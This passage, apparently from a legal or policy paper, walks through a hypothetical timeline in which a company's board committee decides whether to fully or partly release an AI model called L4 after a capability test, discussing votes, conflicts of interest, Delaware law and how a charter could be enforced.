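| 8 | The chief executive recommends a full release, answers questions for an hour and leaves. |
| 9–13 | The evaluator repeats the test with more computing time. L4 scores 104. |
| 14 | The safety staff propose releasing L4 only to 50 vetted security firms. |
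| 16 | The committee unanimously rejects a full release and approves the limited one by three votes to one. |
| 21 | The board receives the committee's reasons and the dissent. The limited release begins. |
| 46 | Larkfield publishes the summary. |

In this example, the chief executive's absence from the vote matters less than the members' access to the evaluator. If the committee had relied on the original file, its members would have voted on a score of 92 and might have approved the full release, even with the chief executive out of the room. The committee also needed an evaluator who was available that week and the authority to order another test. A company would have to arrange both in advance.

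Suppose the chief executive disputes the trigger on Day 1. The testers gave L4 a tool that customers will not have, and the chief executive says L4's realistic score is 84. The committee can meet by telephone the next day, which Delaware law allows. If three members accept the argument, the review ends and they record their reasons, but if they split two to two, the review continues. The chief executive loses little, because he or she can repeat the argument on Day 8, when the members will know more about the tests.

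A chief executive who released L4 anyway on Day 3 would break the charter. Any committee member could order the company to withdraw the model, and the board could dismiss the chief executive. If employees ignored the order, a stockholder could ask a court to enforce the charter. A court order would work only if the model was still running on Larkfield's computers. If the company had published the model's weights, other people could keep using their copies.

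A conflict on the committee could also delay the decision. Suppose Larkfield's lawyers discover on Day 18 that one of the three members who voted for the limited release is married to an executive who owns shares in the data-centre supplier. Without that vote, the result is two to one, and the approval lapses because it needs three votes. An alternate takes the seat but has only one day to read the file before the committee's deadline. If the committee cannot decide by then, the other disinterested directors have until Day 26, and L4 stays in restricted testing.

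The draft rule is stricter here than Section 144's test for conflicted deals, under which two of the three remaining members would be enough. If neither alternate were available, the company's bylaws could let the remaining members choose another director as a substitute, but Delaware law would require their choice to be unanimous.

If the conflicted member had instead cast the only vote against the limited release, the approval would still have stood with three valid votes. A more cautious rule would require a new vote in either case, because the conflicted member had spent more than a week discussing the model with the others.
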